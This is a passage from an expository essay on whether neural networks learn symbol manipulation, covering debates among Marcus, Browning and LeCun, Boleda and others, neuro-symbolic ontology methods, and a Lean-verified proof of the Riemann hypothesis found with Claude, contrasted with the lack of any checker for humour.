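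Saba (2024) goes further in *Reinterpreting ‘the Company a Word Keeps’* and predicts that language models will always fail at some inferences. Saba asked several models whether "Madrid" could replace "the capital of Spain" in "Maria thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". They said it could, which turns the sentence into "Maria thinks Madrid was not always Madrid". Saba also told the models that Olga is a client and that Devon knows all clients are students. They concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student, although they had not been told that Devon knows she is a client.

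Saba's explanation is that networks represent only what words refer to, so two names for the same city are interchangeable. This is doubtful, because a language model computes different vectors for "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain", so it could treat them differently. The prediction is also easy to test, since a single model that reliably handled new examples of this kind would refute it. Saba's results come from 2024 models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.

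Marcus's view is harder to refute, because every network has something built in. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a transformer's attention mechanism resembles the way an ordinary computer looks up an address in memory. But Marcus also made a testable claim, that the deep learning systems of the time could not reliably acquire symbol manipulation, however they were trained. The attention heads that track the roles A and B, and GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on scrambled alphabets, are strong evidence that later networks can.

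In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun agree that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation, but they think networks can learn it, as children learn long multiplication at school. They suggest that people's inner symbolic thought comes from outer practices such as language and mathematics. They also note that critics have repeatedly declared that networks had reached their limit, first because of certain mathematical functions, then because of the difficulty of training, and later because of the shortage of labelled data, and that researchers overcame each problem.

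Marcus replies that past success is weak evidence about the next problem, and that infants generalise abstract patterns long before they start school. He also objects that a system that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid, because how a system develops is separate from how it works afterwards.

The view that networks can learn to manipulate symbols would be hard to defend if errors persisted however much training they had. Browning and LeCun give an example from the image generator DALL-E. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel, which is another case of the binding problem. Such errors still occurred in 2025, but Griffiths and colleagues judge that the gap between networks and people in combining familiar parts in new ways was smaller than ever.

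### Two levels, or a mixture

Griffiths and colleagues think the two sides are often answering different questions. They borrow a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr illustrated with a bird. Aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly, while its feathers, muscles and bones explain how. In the same way, logic and grammar may describe the problem a mind has to solve, while something like a neural network describes the process that solves it.

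They argue that the usual evidence for symbols in the mind no longer distinguishes symbols from vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed to people's ability to produce endless new thoughts from familiar parts, but language models also do this. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data had. People are also less logical than the symbolic theory suggests. Their knowledge of the world distorts their judgement of whether an argument is valid, as it does in language models.

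Symbols still matter in this account because networks learned these abilities from data that symbolic systems produced, including language, computer code and mathematics. Griffiths and colleagues ask for new evidence about people's thought processes, such as comparisons of people's errors and reaction times with those of networks. If people's errors matched those of a rule-following program, and no network could reproduce them, symbols would again be the better account of how people think.

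One weakness of the networks is how much training data they need. People learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while leading models use trillions. Models trained on as few words as a person hears are much less impressive. People may therefore have something that these networks lack, and built-in symbols are one candidate.

Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that the two have already merged, because language is partly regular and partly messy. "A student are crossing the street" is wrong, but "a group of students" can take either "is" or "are". Word meanings are messier still, and no rule determines exactly when to use "fast" instead of "swift".

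A network can handle both graded and nearly all-or-nothing distinctions because of functions such as the logistic function σ, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Near 0 it gives graded answers, with σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1) = 0.73. Far from 0 it acts almost like a switch, with σ(−6) = 0.002 and σ(6) = 0.998. Training can push a unit into either range.

Boleda's best example of the switch comes from an older translation model. Researchers changed the value of one neuron, and the Spanish for "the interested parties" went from the feminine *las partes interesadas* to the masculine *los partidos interesados*. The article, noun and adjective changed together, as Spanish grammar requires. The meaning also changed, because *partidos* means political parties.

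A reviewer objected that nobody had shown such parts to work as symbols on a larger scale, or to support general logical inference. Boleda concedes that this has been studied much less, but cites signs that models reuse parts across tasks. One of Boleda's main examples is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". But according to Griffiths and colleagues, the circuit breaks when the grammar of the sentence changes slightly. If most circuits turned out to be this fragile, they would be closer to memorised patterns than to rules.

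### What discrete structure inside a network shows

If researchers found a part of a network that behaves like a variable, Marcus could say that reasoning needs symbols, and Hinton could reply that nobody had to build them in. They could both be right, because whether reasoning needs variables is a separate question from whether people have to build them in.

The finding supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that systematic thought needs structure, but not the older practice of writing that structure down by hand in an ontology. The roles A and B mark positions in a pattern, and knowing how a network stores them does not help anyone decide what to write under BRITISH-HUMOUR.

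It is also uncertain whether such a network implements a symbol system or only approximates one. A pocket calculator implements arithmetic, so it adds 2 and 3 in the same way whatever the user is counting. A language model is less consistent. Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings or a change of tone can alter how a model responds to the same dangerous request. Current networks are probably best described as having learned to approximate symbol systems, in some cases very closely. Boleda's term "near-symbolic" seems about right, though Boleda admits that its definition is fuzzy.

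### Language models that build or query ontologies

Engineers can combine symbols and vectors without settling this dispute. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, list many ways to do so. In one, a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a separate program solves them. In another, the model passes a factual question, such as the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, to the knowledge engine Wolfram Alpha.

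Translation into formal language is the weak point. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's formal language the question of whether someone had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular date. The result looked right at first and impressed the Cyc team, but it contained serious errors, including a statement implying that the date was touching the blue object. Valid reasoning from these statements could still have led to a wrong answer. Later models are much better at writing formal languages.

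Saba uses a language model to build an ontology instead of querying one. The model fills in blanks such as "Everyone likes to read a ___ book", and returns words with weights, such as "popular" at 0.9 and "educational" at 0.8. Each list belongs to a named relation, such as "has property" or "can be the object of". A program can then compare two words by their lists:

similarity = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

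Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights that the two words give to item i, or 0 if the item is missing. Saba's adjective lists for "boy" and "lad" share handsome, nice, clever, pretty and funny, and the formula gives a score of about 0.49. Unlike a cosine similarity between word2vec vectors, this score can be traced to specific adjectives. The lists also suggest classes. People buy both cars and books, so some class must include both.

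The weights are less informative than they look. In Saba's example for "car", every verb from "driving" to "chasing" has the same weight, 0.93. The method would also have the problem of reputation, because a model filling in "British people have a ___ sense of humour" would very likely answer "dry", whatever British people actually laugh at.

Researchers also go the other way and turn ontologies into vectors. *Extending Ontologies* (Hila, 2024) describes RDF2vec, which follows links through a knowledge base and treats each path as a sentence. A path might run from Ray Galton to *Hancock's Half Hour* to the BBC. Word2vec then learns vectors from these paths, and the vectors predict missing properties and classes better than earlier methods did. But the vectors no longer contain the ontology's rules, so a program that has only the vectors can measure how far Bill Gates is from a parking meter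 but can't prove, as Cyc can, that he isn't one. Hila concludes that every attempt so far has given up either exact or flexible inference to gain the other.

Keeping both symbols and vectors avoids some of this loss. In the Displacer experiments, word vectors and Cyc together solved more analogies than either did alone. A similar split would suit the search for 1970s British sitcoms that use irony but are not satire. A database can check the country and decade exactly, and a language model can judge the irony and satire. If each of those judgements is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be right for only 81% of programmes, and the database checks cannot correct the model's errors.

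### The Riemann hypothesis

Combining networks with symbols has worked best in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis says that ζ(s) = 0 only when the real part of s is 1/2. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

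On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model, Claude. It came with a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At one line a second, reading it nonstop would take more than six months.

Lean has a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if a fixed rule allows it. For example, given a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, it accepts Q, whatever P and Q are about. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, which other programmers wrote independently, also found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*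 (Sutherland, 2026) reports that it took less than 28 minutes.

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore also covers the statement. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had examined it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and the community then certified the proof as correct.

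The vectors and the symbols did different jobs. Claude's learned representations helped find the proof by choosing useful steps from an enormous number of legal ones, and nobody has been able to write explicit rules that do this well. The definitions, the goal and the test of each step were symbolic. Belle and Marcus classify an earlier system of this type, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, as neurosymbolic because it joins a language model to Lean. A defender of pure networks could answer that Lean is a tool outside the network, much as paper is outside a mathematician's head. Either way, nobody could have trusted the network's output so quickly without a symbolic check.

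The proof also undermines a common argument for symbols, that people can understand them. Every line of it is explicit, yet mathematicians still needed somebody to explain it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft for human readers, but the draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

### A joke has no checker

A reliable checker makes an unreliable generator useful. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each try, the chance that at least one of 500 independent tries is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The proof checker Lean will then identify any correct proof.

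Suppose that 1% of a model's jokes are good, and that a program screens them, accepting 80% of the good jokes and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 500 jokes, it accepts 4 of the 5 good ones and about 50 of the 495 bad ones, so only about 7% of the accepted jokes are good. Writing 5,000 jokes would produce more good ones, but the proportion of accepted jokes that are good would stay the same.

A more accurate judge would help, but researchers can measure its accuracy only against people's reactions, and people disagree, as the British and American ratings of *Yes, Prime Minister* showed. Running the kernel again can settle a disagreement about a proof, but two viewers who disagree about a joke may both be right about what they find funny.

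The proof also began with a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts could examine and accept. Nobody has written a definition of British humour that experts would accept in the same way, so even a perfect checker would have nothing definite to check against.

Some questions about comedy have right answers. A program can confirm the year of a broadcast, or use a dictionary to check that the word in a pun has two meanings. Symbols are useful for these checks, but a pun can pass all of them without being funny. The closest test of that is an audience's reaction, and another audience may react differently.
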